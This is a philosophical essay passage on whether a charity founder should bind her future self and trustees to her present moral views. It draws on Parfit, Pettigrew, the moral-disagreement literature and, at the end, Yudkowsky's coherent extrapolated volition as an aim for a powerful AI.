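Unselfish people can face the same problem as the prisoners. In another of Parfit's cases, two parents who can't communicate must each choose between saving their own child from some harm and saving the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If each saves their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. The prisoners and the parents have different motives, but in both cases the theory they follow gives different people different aims.

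A rule that everyone should make their own present values decisive has the same feature. Two founders with different good causes might each spend half a fortune on lawyers, trying to get control of the other's fund. Each might be doing the best she could for her own cause given what the other was doing, yet both causes would end up with less than if neither had tried. This doesn't show that either founder misjudged her own situation, but it is a strong reason for them to agree on another rule beforehand if they can.

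### If it matters who I am, why not when?

An egoist asks the moralist why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Sidgwick noticed that somebody could similarly ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later, and why he should care about his own future feelings any more than about other people's. Parfit developed this into what he calls the appeal to full relativity, which can be set out in five steps.

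1. Egoists deny that every reason is a reason for everybody. Your headache gives you a reason to fetch an aspirin, but it may give me none.
2. So whether something is a reason can depend on who I am.
3. Anyone who decides what to do decides at a particular time. The question is always what I should do now, and "now" picks out a time much as "I" picks out a person.
4. So if a reason can have force for one person and not for another, it can also have force for a person at one time and not at another.
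5. Egoists can't accept this, because they think that the reasons I'll have at seventy are already reasons for me today. They owe some explanation of why "I" is special and "now" isn't.

The obvious explanation for why an egoist should care about his later selves is that a good thing is just as good whenever it comes. But it's also just as good whoever gets it, so the same reasoning supports the moralist's claim that he should care about other people.

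That leaves an egoist two options. He can accept that time matters as well as identity and adopt the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves their present aims. Or he can decide that neither matters and become impartial, so that a stranger's pain gives him a reason to act, just as his own future pain does.

The present-aim theory depends on what a person wants now, which can include things about the future, so it doesn't recommend living for the moment. Parfit imagines a man in agony that will end for good in a minute. He can press a button that stops the pain at once, but it will return a few minutes later and last for fifty years. If he cared only about his present feelings, he would press it, which is absurd. Even in agony, though, he presumably wants to avoid fifty more years of it, so the theory gives him a reason not to press the button. Parfit's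 preferred version also treats some aims as irrational, and it can require people to care equally about every part of their own future, provided it doesn't require them to care about this most.

Past desires give the argument some independent support. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. Then he lost the desire, without deciding that poetry mattered any less. Few people would say he still had a strong reason to write poems. If a desire stops counting once it's over, an egoist needs to explain why one that hasn't begun yet should count in full. This is a problem mainly for egoists who define self-interest as getting what one wants over a whole life. It doesn't arise for those who care only about pleasure, because nobody can improve a past pleasure.

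The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that, on the simplest version of the present-aim theory, someone who expects his aims to change may have good reason to lay "traps and insurmountable obstacles" for his future self. He thought this version failed to require even elementary consistency in conduct over time. Nagel once argued that reasons hold at all times and for all people, which rules out ethical egoism as well as the present-aim theory, though Parfit reports that he later accepted that some reasons are relative.

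Parfit answers that having a reason to set a trap today and a reason to dismantle it next year is not contradictory. Egoists already accept that one person can have reason to do what another has reason to undo. If this kind of conflict counts against a theory, it counts against egoism as well as the present-aim theory, which would favour an impartial theory over both.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, replies that egoists don't need a special argument for treating people and times differently. Parfit gives no argument either for thinking that pain matters in a way that the smell of eucalyptus doesn't. He simply finds it obvious, so the dispute comes back to intuition. Adams has a point, since nothing in the analogy can force an egoist to stop believing that his own old age concerns him more than a stranger's does. But egoists can no longer claim that their view needs no defence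 because it is the minimum that rationality requires.

### Whether to respect the values one will have later

So far the argument has mostly concerned interests, but the founder is worried about her values. Nagel imagines a young man who loves risk, spontaneity and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years he'll prefer security, status and wealth. Parfit points out that an egoist who defines self-interest by desires must give both sets of values equal weight. The young man would have to avoid signing petitions that could seriously embarrass him in middle age, even if he now thinks his middle-aged values contemptible. Parfit finds this indefensible because people can give their present and future tastes equal weight, but they can't regard values they now think worthless as no less justified than the ones they now hold.

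This seems to favour the present self. But Parfit also asks why I should assume that I'm more likely to be right now than at some other time. If that doubt is a good one, it also applies to assuming that I'm more likely to be right than other people. Suppose the founder defers to herself at seventy because her older self is just as likely to be right. Then she should also listen to anyone else who is just as likely to be right, and being the same person gives her older self no extra authority.

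She might protest that she expects to grow wiser. Parfit replies that someone who trusts her future judgement and can foresee a particular change of mind has in effect already made it. That's true of changes she can foresee, but the founder may have good grounds to think that she'll understand suffering better in thirty years without having any idea what she'll have learned. She can't adopt those opinions today, so she can only leave herself the power to act on them later.

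### The Russian and his estates

Parfit also argues against egoism from the nature of personal identity. He thinks psychological connections, such as shared memories, intentions and traits of character, are what matters in survival. These connections come in degrees, and when enough of them have gone, he finds it natural to speak of an earlier self and a later self. An egoist can answer that a chain of overlapping connections is enough to preserve what matters, even if the man at the end remembers nothing of the boy at the beginning. But some young people dread becoming someone they would dislike, and see no reason to help that person.

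Parfit describes a young Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. Because he is a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as his corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

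Ordinarily, a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him. If a general tells his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit thinks the wife could still plausibly believe that her husband can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man she loved, who, as she sees it, is no longer there to release her.

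Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this picture undermines itself. If a promise can bind only the self who makes it, the young man has no right to give away land that will belong to his later self. His wife will also have changed in twenty years, so perhaps the promise is no longer hers to keep. The older man will have kept some of his memories and habits even though his politics have changed, and if these make him partly the man she made the promise to, he should have some power to release her. Beck even suggests that if losing his ideals amounts to death, the wife is now his widow and has no standing to revoke anything.

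The point about the land is the serious one, because if the older man is enough like a stranger to lose the power to release his wife, he is also entitled to keep his inheritance as a stranger would be. Parfit's own views on imprudence tend to support this. He discusses a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, and says it is wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to other people. The present self therefore has less right to dispose of the later self's property the more the later self seems like a stranger.

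The founder has a stronger case than the Russian. She already owns her fortune, and if she gives it away and forbids herself to amend the charter, she takes nothing from the woman she will be at seventy that would otherwise belong to somebody else. She would wrong that woman only if she left her destitute.

### Ulysses and the landowner who learned something

In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks, and he tells them to ignore his pleas. In a Ulysses contract, someone with a clear head likewise asks others to overrule what he will say when his judgement fails. Parfit's everyday example is a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. These arrangements are fairly easy to justify, because Ulysses wants to get home both before and after he passes the Sirens, and is unable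 to act on that wish only for a short time in between.

The Russian's case is different because Parfit lets us suppose that nothing has clouded the older man's judgement. He may even have learned something from watching a neighbour give his estate to the peasants in small plots, if most of them lost their land to moneylenders within five years. If he now wants to help the peasants in some other way, he has better reasons than he had at twenty-five, and his wife will defeat the purpose of her promise by keeping it. But he may instead just have grown fond of being rich. He would ask for his land back in either case, so his wife can't tell from the request which is true.

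People often grow wiser, but ideals also fade and judgement often declines, and we can't safely assume in general that either is more likely. Parfit observes that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

The young man could have asked for a more careful promise. His wife could agree to refuse if he only wanted the money, and to consent if he could show her that the gift would hurt the peasants. This would protect his plan against greed but still let him change it in response to evidence. He would also depend on her judgement, because she would have to decide which kind of request he was making, and she would be living on the estate herself.

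### Pettigrew's average of selves

The Russian and his wife have to choose one of his selves over the other. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes a compromise between selves. Pettigrew came to the problem after struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. One of his examples resembles the Russian's case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision if he accepts. He wants to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he'll prefer to give the money to his children.

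Pettigrew suggests that a person in this position should treat himself as a collective whose members have different values. He should score each option by the values of his past, present and future selves, give each self a weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted average.

Suppose for simplicity that only two of Fernando's selves count. His present self scores the pledge at 10 and keeping the money for his children at 4. His retired self scores them at 5 and 8. With equal weights, the pledge averages 7.5 and keeping the money averages 6, so he should sign. He should refuse only if his present self gets less than a third of the weight.

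The answer depends on the scale. If we triple both of the retired man's scores, his preferences stay the same, but the averages become 12.5 for the pledge and 14 for keeping the money, so Fernando should refuse. The method therefore needs a way to compare how much different selves care, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to finding one. It also needs weights for those selves. Another of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. If her past self gets any weight, she has some reason to accept an invitation to join a band, even though she no longer wants to play. Anybody who agreed that Parfit had no reason to go on writing poems will find that hard to accept.

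The average does have an advantage over simply asking whether one will be glad later. Pettigrew describes a woman, Aneri, who may join the police. She would dislike the lack of independence now, but the job would probably teach her to value conformity, and then it would suit her. Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel, would regret not writing it, but writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she'd regret that too. In a later paper about nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses the worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Ulysses's gratitude is better evidence, because the ropes didn't create his wish to get home. If the founder spent the next thirty years avoiding anyone who disagreed with her, she would probably be delighted with her charter at seventy, but her delight would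 be no evidence of whether it was good.

Weighing one's selves together makes most sense for decisions like Aneri's, where the later self has to live with the result. The later Aneri will put on the uniform every morning, which gives her a claim to consideration even if her new values are no wiser than her old ones. The founder's later selves have a much weaker claim of this kind, because the fund will mostly affect strangers and animals. Like her friends and trustees, they should get a say in the charter mainly if they're likely to be better judges of how to help.

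## Whether one's own moral judgement deserves more trust than other people's

The founder can't find out who judges moral questions well without judging some herself. If she ranks her friends, her trustees and her seventy-year-old self by how wise they seem, the ranking will be only as good as her ability to recognise wisdom. Philosophers know a more general version of this problem, which applies to every faculty a person has.

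### The circle in every check

Someone who doubts her memory can look at old photographs, but then she is trusting her eyes. Zagzebski points out that people can check memory against perception, or perception against what others tell them, but cannot check all their faculties without relying on some of them. *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (Fricker, 2014) explains how Foley draws this lesson from Descartes, who used clear reasoning to prove that a good God exists and then relied on God's goodness to guarantee that clear reasoning is sound.

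Foley concludes that the best people can do is reflect hard, from their own perspective, on whether their picture of the world, including how they learn about it, is coherent. If it is, they are believing responsibly, though they could still be wrong, since a brain in a vat might pass the same test. Zagzebski adds that a circular test is better than none, because many beliefs fail it.

Circularity is especially hard to avoid in ethics. In this debate, a moral intuition is a judgement that seems true to someone who hasn't reasoned her way to it. The founder's conviction that a pig's pain matters is probably one. She can check whether it fits with what she thinks about dogs and babies, but those views are also her own intuitions.

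So she has to rely on her moral judgement in general, but she doesn't have to rely on every verdict she reaches. People can't stop using their memory altogether, but they can admit that they don't remember where they left their keys. In the same way, the founder could go on thinking about ethics while leaving the question of pigs open. The circle also gives her no advantage over other people, because they all face it too. If her moral judgement deserves more trust than theirs, there must be some other reason.

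### Intuitions that guide only the person who has them

Ralph Wedgwood offers such a reason in "The Moral Evil Demons", a chapter in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). He claims that a person may form moral beliefs directly from her current intuitions, without first getting evidence that they are reliable, but that she can't do this with anyone else's. When a trustee tells the founder that animal pain strikes him as unimportant, she learns a fact about him but doesn't acquire his intuition. To draw a moral conclusion from that fact, she also needs to believe that his intuitions are a good guide. Wedgwood infers that she can't be required to trust the trustee's intuitions in the way she trusts her own, because she isn't able to. Feldman and Warfield summarise the result as saying that both sides in a moral dispute can rationally be more confident in their own view.

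The founder obviously can't have the trustee's intuitions. But the argument depends mainly on the premise that an intuition counts for more with the person who has it than with someone who merely knows about it, and that isn't obvious. I can't see through a colleague's eyes either, but if he tells me the kitchen is on fire, his report may be as good a reason to leave as seeing the smoke myself.

Wedgwood's argument also applies to the founder's own past and future intuitions, which she knows only from the outside, just as she knows the trustee's. Unless she has separate evidence that those other intuitions are reliable, she may always side with the one she has now. Wedgwood accepts this. If he learned that he would one day find it admirably tough-minded for the police to torture suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to deteriorate, and he wouldn't feel any pressure to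 change his mind today.

Mogensen (2016), in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, replies with a case in which one's present judgement has no such advantage. He imagines reading for the first time about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but one person is standing on it, and his body will stop the trolley. Diverting the trolley seems permissible to Mogensen. He then goes out for a cigarette and rereads the description just as carefully, and now diverting it seems wrong.

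Mogensen thinks he should then suspend judgement, and that it would be arbitrary to side with the second intuition just because it is the current one. He has no reason to give up his views about other trolley cases, so his doubt about this case comes from the earlier intuition counting against the later one, not from finding his whole method unreliable.

He agrees that Wedgwood should dismiss the future intuition about torture, but for a different reason. Either the present Wedgwood or the future one must be badly mistaken. The present Wedgwood knows a good deal about his own state of mind and can rule out the obvious kinds of bias, but he knows nothing about what will happen to him later. This seems right, and it means the present self's advantage comes from having more information. The founder could have the same kind of information about a close friend, and might lack it about herself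 if she has never examined her own motives carefully.

### Reading the instruments

Another defence of one's own judgement comes from the philosopher David Enoch, who argues in "Not Just a Truthometer" (2010) that I can't think of myself only as an instrument like a thermometer. If two thermometers with equally good records differ by ten degrees, it makes sense to trust neither. But when you and I disagree, I have to use my own judgement to decide how reliable either of us is. So if I have good reasons for believing something and you deny it, I may treat your denial as some evidence that you are less reliable on the subject than I had supposed.

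This depends on my being allowed to treat someone as less reliable because they reject the disputed belief. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, gives a case where this would plainly be wrong. Two friends who have always been equally good at splitting restaurant bills work out their shares, and one gets $43 and the other $49. The first can't reasonably conclude that her friend made a mistake just because her own answer was $43. Vavova defends a principle called Independence, according to which I should set aside the disputed belief and my reasoning for it before deciding how much the other person's opinion should change mine. The philosopher David Christensen argues that without some such principle, a novice could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that his own belief is true and so they must all be wrong.

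Enoch is right that nobody else can do the founder's judging for her, but she can use her own judgement to conclude that she has been trusting it too much. Similarly, a football referee can only see with his own eyes, but he can learn from replays that he misses fouls on the far side of the pitch and that his assistant doesn't. Enoch's subtitle, which recommends taking oneself seriously "(but not too seriously)", allows for that conclusion.

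### Self-trust as something valuable in itself

Robert Pasnau defends holding firm without claiming that people who do so are more likely to be right. Mogensen reports that Pasnau thinks self-trust has value in itself, so people can be justified in keeping a view even when they have no independent reason to prefer it to somebody else's. Pasnau thinks this value is especially important for moral questions and others central to who a person is. It would be pig-headed to refuse to change one's mind about how much sugar goes in a cake. But if the founder gave up a conviction she had lived by for forty years, even though the opposing arguments had not convinced her, her beliefs would no longer reflect how the matter looks to her.

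Pasnau has to assume that something other than evidence can be a good reason to believe, which Fricker denies. She argues that loyalty, politeness or respect might give me a reason to want to believe something, but have no bearing on whether it's true. She is arguing against the idea that we owe it to other people to believe them, but her objection applies equally to the idea that we owe it to ourselves. The founder's belief about animals will direct how a fortune is spent, and being true to herself doesn't make the animals any better off.

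Even if Pasnau is right, his argument helps the founder less than she might hope, because her trustees' self-trust must be valuable too. The fixed draft would protect her convictions by making generations of trustees carry out a principle they may not care about. The value of self-trust is therefore a poor reason to let one person's moral beliefs govern everyone else's work, though it is a reason to let people keep their own.

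### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Foley thinks that trusting oneself gives one reason to trust others. People trust their own faculties without proof that they are reliable. They also learn much of what they believe from parents, teachers and neighbours, who learned from similar sources, and human minds work in broadly similar ways across times and cultures. Foley concludes that people risk inconsistency if they trust what these influences and faculties have produced in themselves but not what they have produced in others. People should therefore give others' opinions some trust by default, which they can withdraw if they have evidence against those opinions.

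Foley's argument depends on other people being like me, and that limits what it can show. When somebody disagrees with me, that is some evidence that his mind works differently or that different influences shaped it. As Mogensen observes, the argument therefore ends up favouring people who hold firm when others disagree. It is weakest where the founder most needs help, because her trustees in two hundred years, though they will still have human minds, will have had teachers she can't imagine.

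Zagzebski doubts that much follows from shared sources of belief. Someone could learn 90% of their beliefs from a group of people and be reliable even though no particular member of the group is. The group as a whole may even have been unreliable but happened to pass on its more accurate beliefs. She instead argues from shared faculties against each of the three grades of epistemic egoism.

She begins with the extreme egoist, who never treats another person's belief as a reason for her own. The egoist will discover with her own eyes and memory that certain people are usually right, just as she discovers that grass grows. She accepts other conclusions she reaches this way, so she may accept this one and take those people's word. She is now a strong egoist, who thinks she may listen to reliable people but doesn't have to. But if she judges with her own faculties that someone is reliable and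 finds no reason to doubt him, ignoring him goes against those faculties. So she ought to listen, which makes her a weak egoist.

The weak egoist still wants evidence that other people are reliable before she gives their judgement any weight. She never demanded such evidence about herself, because she had to trust her own careful efforts to find the truth before she could collect any evidence. Other people make careful efforts too, so Zagzebski concludes that consistency requires the egoist to trust them without first having such evidence and, other things being equal, to trust them as much as she trusts herself.

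This works only for somebody who cares more about the truth than about her own faculties. Zagzebski admits that a woman who favoured her own faculties just because they were hers would be consistent, but says she would be an ethical egoist in intellectual matters, which few people want to be. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), a summary of her book, counts two incoherent forms of egoism instead of three and shows that the resulting duty is modest. Another person's belief always gives me some reason to share it, but that reason may be easy to override. She compares this to presuming people innocent until proven guilty. She also thinks each person has to decide when to hold on to beliefs that are part of who she is. A founder who accepted this could keep her conviction about animals, provided she had honestly considered the trustee's view.

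Moral antirealists can reject Zagzebski's assumption that everyone is after the truth. If there are no moral truths, the founder and the trustee may not be seeking the same thing. His opinion would then be useful to her mainly as a hint about what she might come to care about on reflection. Mogensen doesn't claim that his conclusions extend to disagreements about what is funny or disgusting, and some antirealists would say that ethics is more like those. So the argument for trusting other people's moral judgement depends on there being moral truths, or at least on people's values being similar enough for one person's reflection to guide another's.

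### A stranger's intuition

Mogensen wants a stronger conclusion than Foley's, one that doesn't depend on evidence that the other person is like me. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. I may rely on my moral intuitions without first having evidence that they are reliable.
2. This is true of my intuitions at other times as well as the ones I have now. Otherwise I could ignore what I thought about the trolley before my cigarette.
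3. The fact that an intuition is mine doesn't explain why it deserves this trust.
4. So when I learn that a stranger has a moral intuition, I have as strong an initial reason to accept it as I would if I had it myself, other things being equal.
5. So if the stranger's intuition contradicts mine, and neither of us has anything else to go on, I should suspend judgement.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which Mogensen supports with one of Parfit's thought experiments. Suppose an accident has fatally injured me, but surgeons will move half of my brain into another body. The survivor will have my memories and character, and I know that he will think it permissible to divert the trolley. On a common view of personal identity, he will be me if he is the only survivor, but if the surgeons also succeed with the other half, there will be two survivors with an equal claim to be me, and neither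 will be. So if only my own future intuitions deserved my trust now, learning that the second operation would work would remove my reason to take the first survivor's intuition seriously, even if the second survivor would share it. Mogensen finds this bizarre, and it's hard to disagree.

A defender of self-trust might say that psychological connection matters here and identity doesn't, as Parfit said about survival. Mogensen answers that testimony also creates psychological connections, because your belief causes mine when I believe what you tell me. A gullible man might believe one assertion after another from a speaker he has no reason to trust. If connections justified trust, each assertion he accepted would give him slightly more reason to accept the next. The effect would be tiny, but it would be strange if repeating a bad habit made it any more reasonable.

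Mogensen rejects identity and connection as grounds for giving one's own intuitions special standing. He concludes that no other relation could justify it either, because he can see no natural candidate. This doesn't prove the point, but anyone who still claims that standing has to say what justifies it.

The conclusion is also limited to what he calls brute conflicts, in which two people see a matter differently though neither is ignorant of a relevant fact or reasoning badly. His example is two people who agree about everything else in ethics but not about whether consensual incest is wrong. He concedes that it's often hard to show that a familiar moral controversy is a brute conflict. The founder's dispute with her trustee may not be one. The trustee might believe that fish can't feel pain, or his liking for bacon might be clouding his judgement. Either would give her a reason to discount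 his opinion without assuming that hers is correct. He might find a similar reason to discount hers.

### Finding out whom to trust

Fricker rejects any general rule that trusting ourselves commits us to trusting other people. She thinks we have to find out who is trustworthy about what. People share much the same mental faculties, but how reliable they are about anything interesting depends on their training, experience and care. A patient can trust her doctor because she knows the doctor went to a good medical school, without comparing the doctor with herself. Nearly everyone is reliable about obvious facts, such as whether there is a table in the room, but nobody needs to be told those. Fricker says Foley's appeal to shared upbringing supports trusting people from a similar background, but not strangers in general.

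Fricker also responds to the charge of inconsistency. Suppose the only way to escape a predator is over a rotten-looking bridge. You have to trust that bridge, but if you survive, you can consistently refuse to cross others like it. She thinks self-trust is similar, because we have to rely on our own faculties but can avoid relying on other people's.

The bridge is a good answer if the only argument for self-trust is that we have no choice. We do have to trust our faculties as a whole, but we don't have to trust each moral intuition. The founder, for example, can leave open whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's. So if necessity is what entitles her to trust herself, it doesn't entitle her to trust her verdict on that question, and the fixed draft would make verdicts of that kind permanent.

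Checking an individual's track record is also harder in ethics than in medicine. People with no medical knowledge can count how many of a doctor's patients recover, but to count someone's moral successes, the founder needs a view about which moral judgements were right. She might look for people whose families opposed slavery early, or who spoke up for an unpopular group before it was fashionable, but she would be judging them by her own values.

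She can avoid this by checking whether a trustee knows the facts about animals, whether he has thought about the question for long, whether he contradicts himself and whether he stands to gain from his answer. These checks will rule out many bad judges, but a trustee could pass them all and still think that animal pain counts for nothing.

### Ann, Beth and Clarisse

Vavova offers a different limit on how much other people's disagreement should matter. She defends conciliationism, the view that disagreeing with an epistemic peer should make a person less confident. On her definition, which she takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, a person counts someone as a peer on a question if they think the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it. Critics object that people disagree with their peers about morality all the time, so conciliationists would have to suspend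 judgement about most moral questions. Vavova replies that many moral disputes are really about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murderers, and that many of the others aren't between peers.

She describes three women who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees with you about many others, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you about all of them. Independence requires you to set aside whatever is in dispute before you assess each woman's judgement. That leaves plenty of evidence about Ann's judgement but almost none about Clarisse's, so you have no grounds for calling Clarisse a peer. Ann's disagreement should therefore trouble you most.

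Elga makes the same point with an example about Jennifer Lopez. If you set aside what the tabloids say, you can still have an opinion of her. But if you set aside your beliefs that human beings have bodies and that the Earth exists, there's no answer to what you would think of her, because you would have nothing left to base an opinion on. Likewise, there's no answer to how reliable you would think Clarisse is about morality if you set aside all your moral beliefs.

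It would be circular to dismiss Clarisse as a bad judge on the grounds that she is wrong about nearly everything in ethics. Your only evidence that she's wrong would be the beliefs she disputes, and she could make the same argument about you.

Vavova reasons differently. She thinks that once you have set aside the disputed beliefs, you have no reason to consider Clarisse either your equal or your inferior. Conciliationism then gives you no guidance on whether to change your mind. Vavova rejects a stricter rule that would require you to move towards the view of anyone who disagreed with you, unless you had independent grounds for thinking yourself the better judge. Under that rule, if you met someone who disagreed with you about everything, including whether snow is white, you would have to give up all your beliefs. She thinks that would be a general scepticism that has little to do with disagreement.

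So Vavova's reply isn't circular, but it gives you no positive reason to go on believing what you did. She admits that carrying on looks like "epistemic narcissism". She answers that conciliationism deals with one kind of evidence, and that a complete theory of rationality, which nobody has yet, must deal with the rest. Meanwhile, anyone who carries on believing is presumably relying on the advance trust they give their own intuitions. Mogensen asked whether they should extend that trust to other people's intuitions too. His argument never assumed that the other person was a peer, so Vavova's reply doesn't answer it.

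It also has the awkward consequence that the stranger your moral views are, the fewer peers you have, and the less anyone's disagreement can count against you as peer disagreement. Almost no one's disagreement would count against Clarisse in this way. She might have other reasons to doubt herself, such as signs of illness or bias, but she'd be unlikely to look for them if disagreement never bothered her.

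The founder's position is much more ordinary. She will choose her first trustees because she respects their judgement, so one who differs from her only about animals will be like Ann. How much she should yield depends partly on numbers. Vavova suggests that if a hundred peers split evenly, you should move towards suspending judgement, but if seventy agree with you, you may stay fairly confident. It also depends on the belief. Almost nobody denies that pain is bad, and Vavova sees no reason to doubt it because a few people do. Vavova thinks difficult questions of principle are different, because the evidence is unclear and people should have been cautious about them even before anyone disagreed. One such question is whether relieving suffering matters more than anything else money can buy, as the founder believes.

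### From believing to imposing

Suppose Wedgwood is right after all, and the founder may rationally keep her view about animals whatever the trustee thinks. By the same argument, the trustee may rationally keep his. A right to believe something can't include a right to settle the matter for everyone, because they would both have that right and they can't both settle it. So whose view the fund follows has to depend on something else, perhaps her ownership of the money, the terms on which he took the job, or a procedure they both accept.

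Ownership gives her a good deal of authority. She could spend her whole fortune on animal shelters this year without convincing anybody, and people who dislike her aims needn't become trustees, so the fixed draft is hardly tyranny. But it has to meet a higher standard than belief does. She can reasonably believe something while admitting that she may be wrong, because she can change her mind later, whereas nobody will be able to change the charter. How sure she needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who else could have caught it.

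She also knows less about her future opponents than they will know about her. If she learned only that the trustees in two hundred years would think animal pain unimportant, she might suspect, as Wedgwood did about his future self, that something had gone wrong with them. They might suspect the same about her, but they could read her letters and two more centuries of argument about animals. If they are honest, they will be better able to work out which side made the mistake, but the fixed draft will prevent them from acting on the answer.

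Mogensen's argument doesn't support the open draft either. If the founder ought to suspend judgement about animals, so should the trustee. If he refused, and had sole control of the fund, he would be letting his own intuition settle the question after she had declined to let hers settle it. An undecided founder would do better to require some spending on both people and animals, and to let the trustees stop funding either one only if somebody else consents.

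The founder could also attach her reasons for caring about animals to the charter and require the trustees to publish a reply before they stopped funding work on animals. If Zagzebski is right that another person's belief always counts for something, the trustees owe the founder at least a reply.

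## Relying on what humanity would want after reflection

The founder could trust other people's moral judgement without trusting the opinions they hold today. The trustee who thinks that animal pain counts for nothing might change his mind if he knew more about pigs, and she might change hers about something else. So she could write a charter that tells the trustees to spend the money on whatever people in general would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Nobody's present values, including hers, would then decide how the money is spent. But the trustees could follow this charter only if people would want roughly the same things after learning and thinking more.

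In 2004, Yudkowsky worked out the fullest version of this idea, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, while asking what a supremely powerful AI should aim at. He changed his mind about parts of it within two days, and says in his essay that it is already obsolete. The main outline survives in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI safety.

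### What Fred would have chosen

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A does what he asked without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out that choice from what we know about him.

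Besides correcting for missing facts, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In another of his examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. So the murder isn't part of Fred's volition, although he wants it now. Growing up together matters because people form their values partly by dealing with each other, and someone who did all his thinking in a padded cell might turn out quite differently.

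Yudkowsky would put less trust in an extrapolation with a lot of "spread", which means that Fred's reflection could easily go several ways, or "muddle", which means that his wishes contradict each other. He would also trust it less the greater its "distance", or how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today. Fred would agree with a result at a short distance as soon as he heard the reasons, but at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

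### When people want different things

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would consider how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people would still disagree after reflection, it should leave the choice to them. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody might object to an AI that turned them into paperclips and still want different things on their pizza.

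If hardly any of what people would want after reflection cohered, Yudkowsky would want the attempt to fail visibly and safely rather than force an answer. He would let the programmers try two or three definitions of what people want, but would be very reluctant to let them search through sixteen for one that worked.

He also means the procedure to be a starting point. It would first find out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a legislature or nothing at all. That's why he begins with humanity as a whole rather than giving each person a separate wish. A collective procedure could later split into individual ones if people wanted that. But separate individuals could never rewrite the rules for how they affect each other, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

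Arbital compares weighing people's wishes to a parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for anyone unsure which moral theory is right. Each faction has limited influence and can use most of it on whatever it cares about most. That would suit the founder, because a few people who cared strongly about animals could protect them if everyone else was nearly indifferent.

In 2023, though, Yudkowsky added a note accepting an objection from Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, the factions bargain on the understanding that a random one becomes dictator if they can't agree. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to make a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99% all want the same heaven, the expected value to them of failed negotiations is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give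 the 1% everything in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should bargain from this starting point. He adds that anyone who might miss the flaw, potentially including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to carry out his proposal.

### Why the designers shouldn't extrapolate only themselves

The people who build such an AI could extrapolate only their own volitions. Yudkowsky thinks this would be unfair, because programmers are ordinary people who happen to have the job, which gives them no claim to a bigger vote. They are also likely to be wrong about something important. He wonders which of our normal practices will look to later generations as slavery looks to us, and says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

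To work out what the designers should do, he imagines that brilliant, careful members of al-Qaeda are writing the AI and are sincerely afraid of making a mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be pointless, since he wouldn't listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an. But he could usefully advise them to distrust their present selves and ask what they and everyone else in the world would want if they knew more. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he ought to follow it too.

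Fairness also gives people less reason to fight. If the designers' values will govern the future, everyone with different values has a reason to stop them or to build an AI first. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence, especially if it hadn't yet announced the answer. Similarly, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, but all three might agree to include everyone's.

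A commenter on the entry doubts that giving every living person equal weight would avoid conflict, because the researchers, investors and regulators involved would lose most of their influence. Rich people might propose weighting by present influence, and parents of large families might want to count future generations. The commenter is right that equal shares aren't the only possible truce. The objection is weaker against the argument from fairness, because somebody's power to block a project isn't usually a reason to think that their values deserve more weight.

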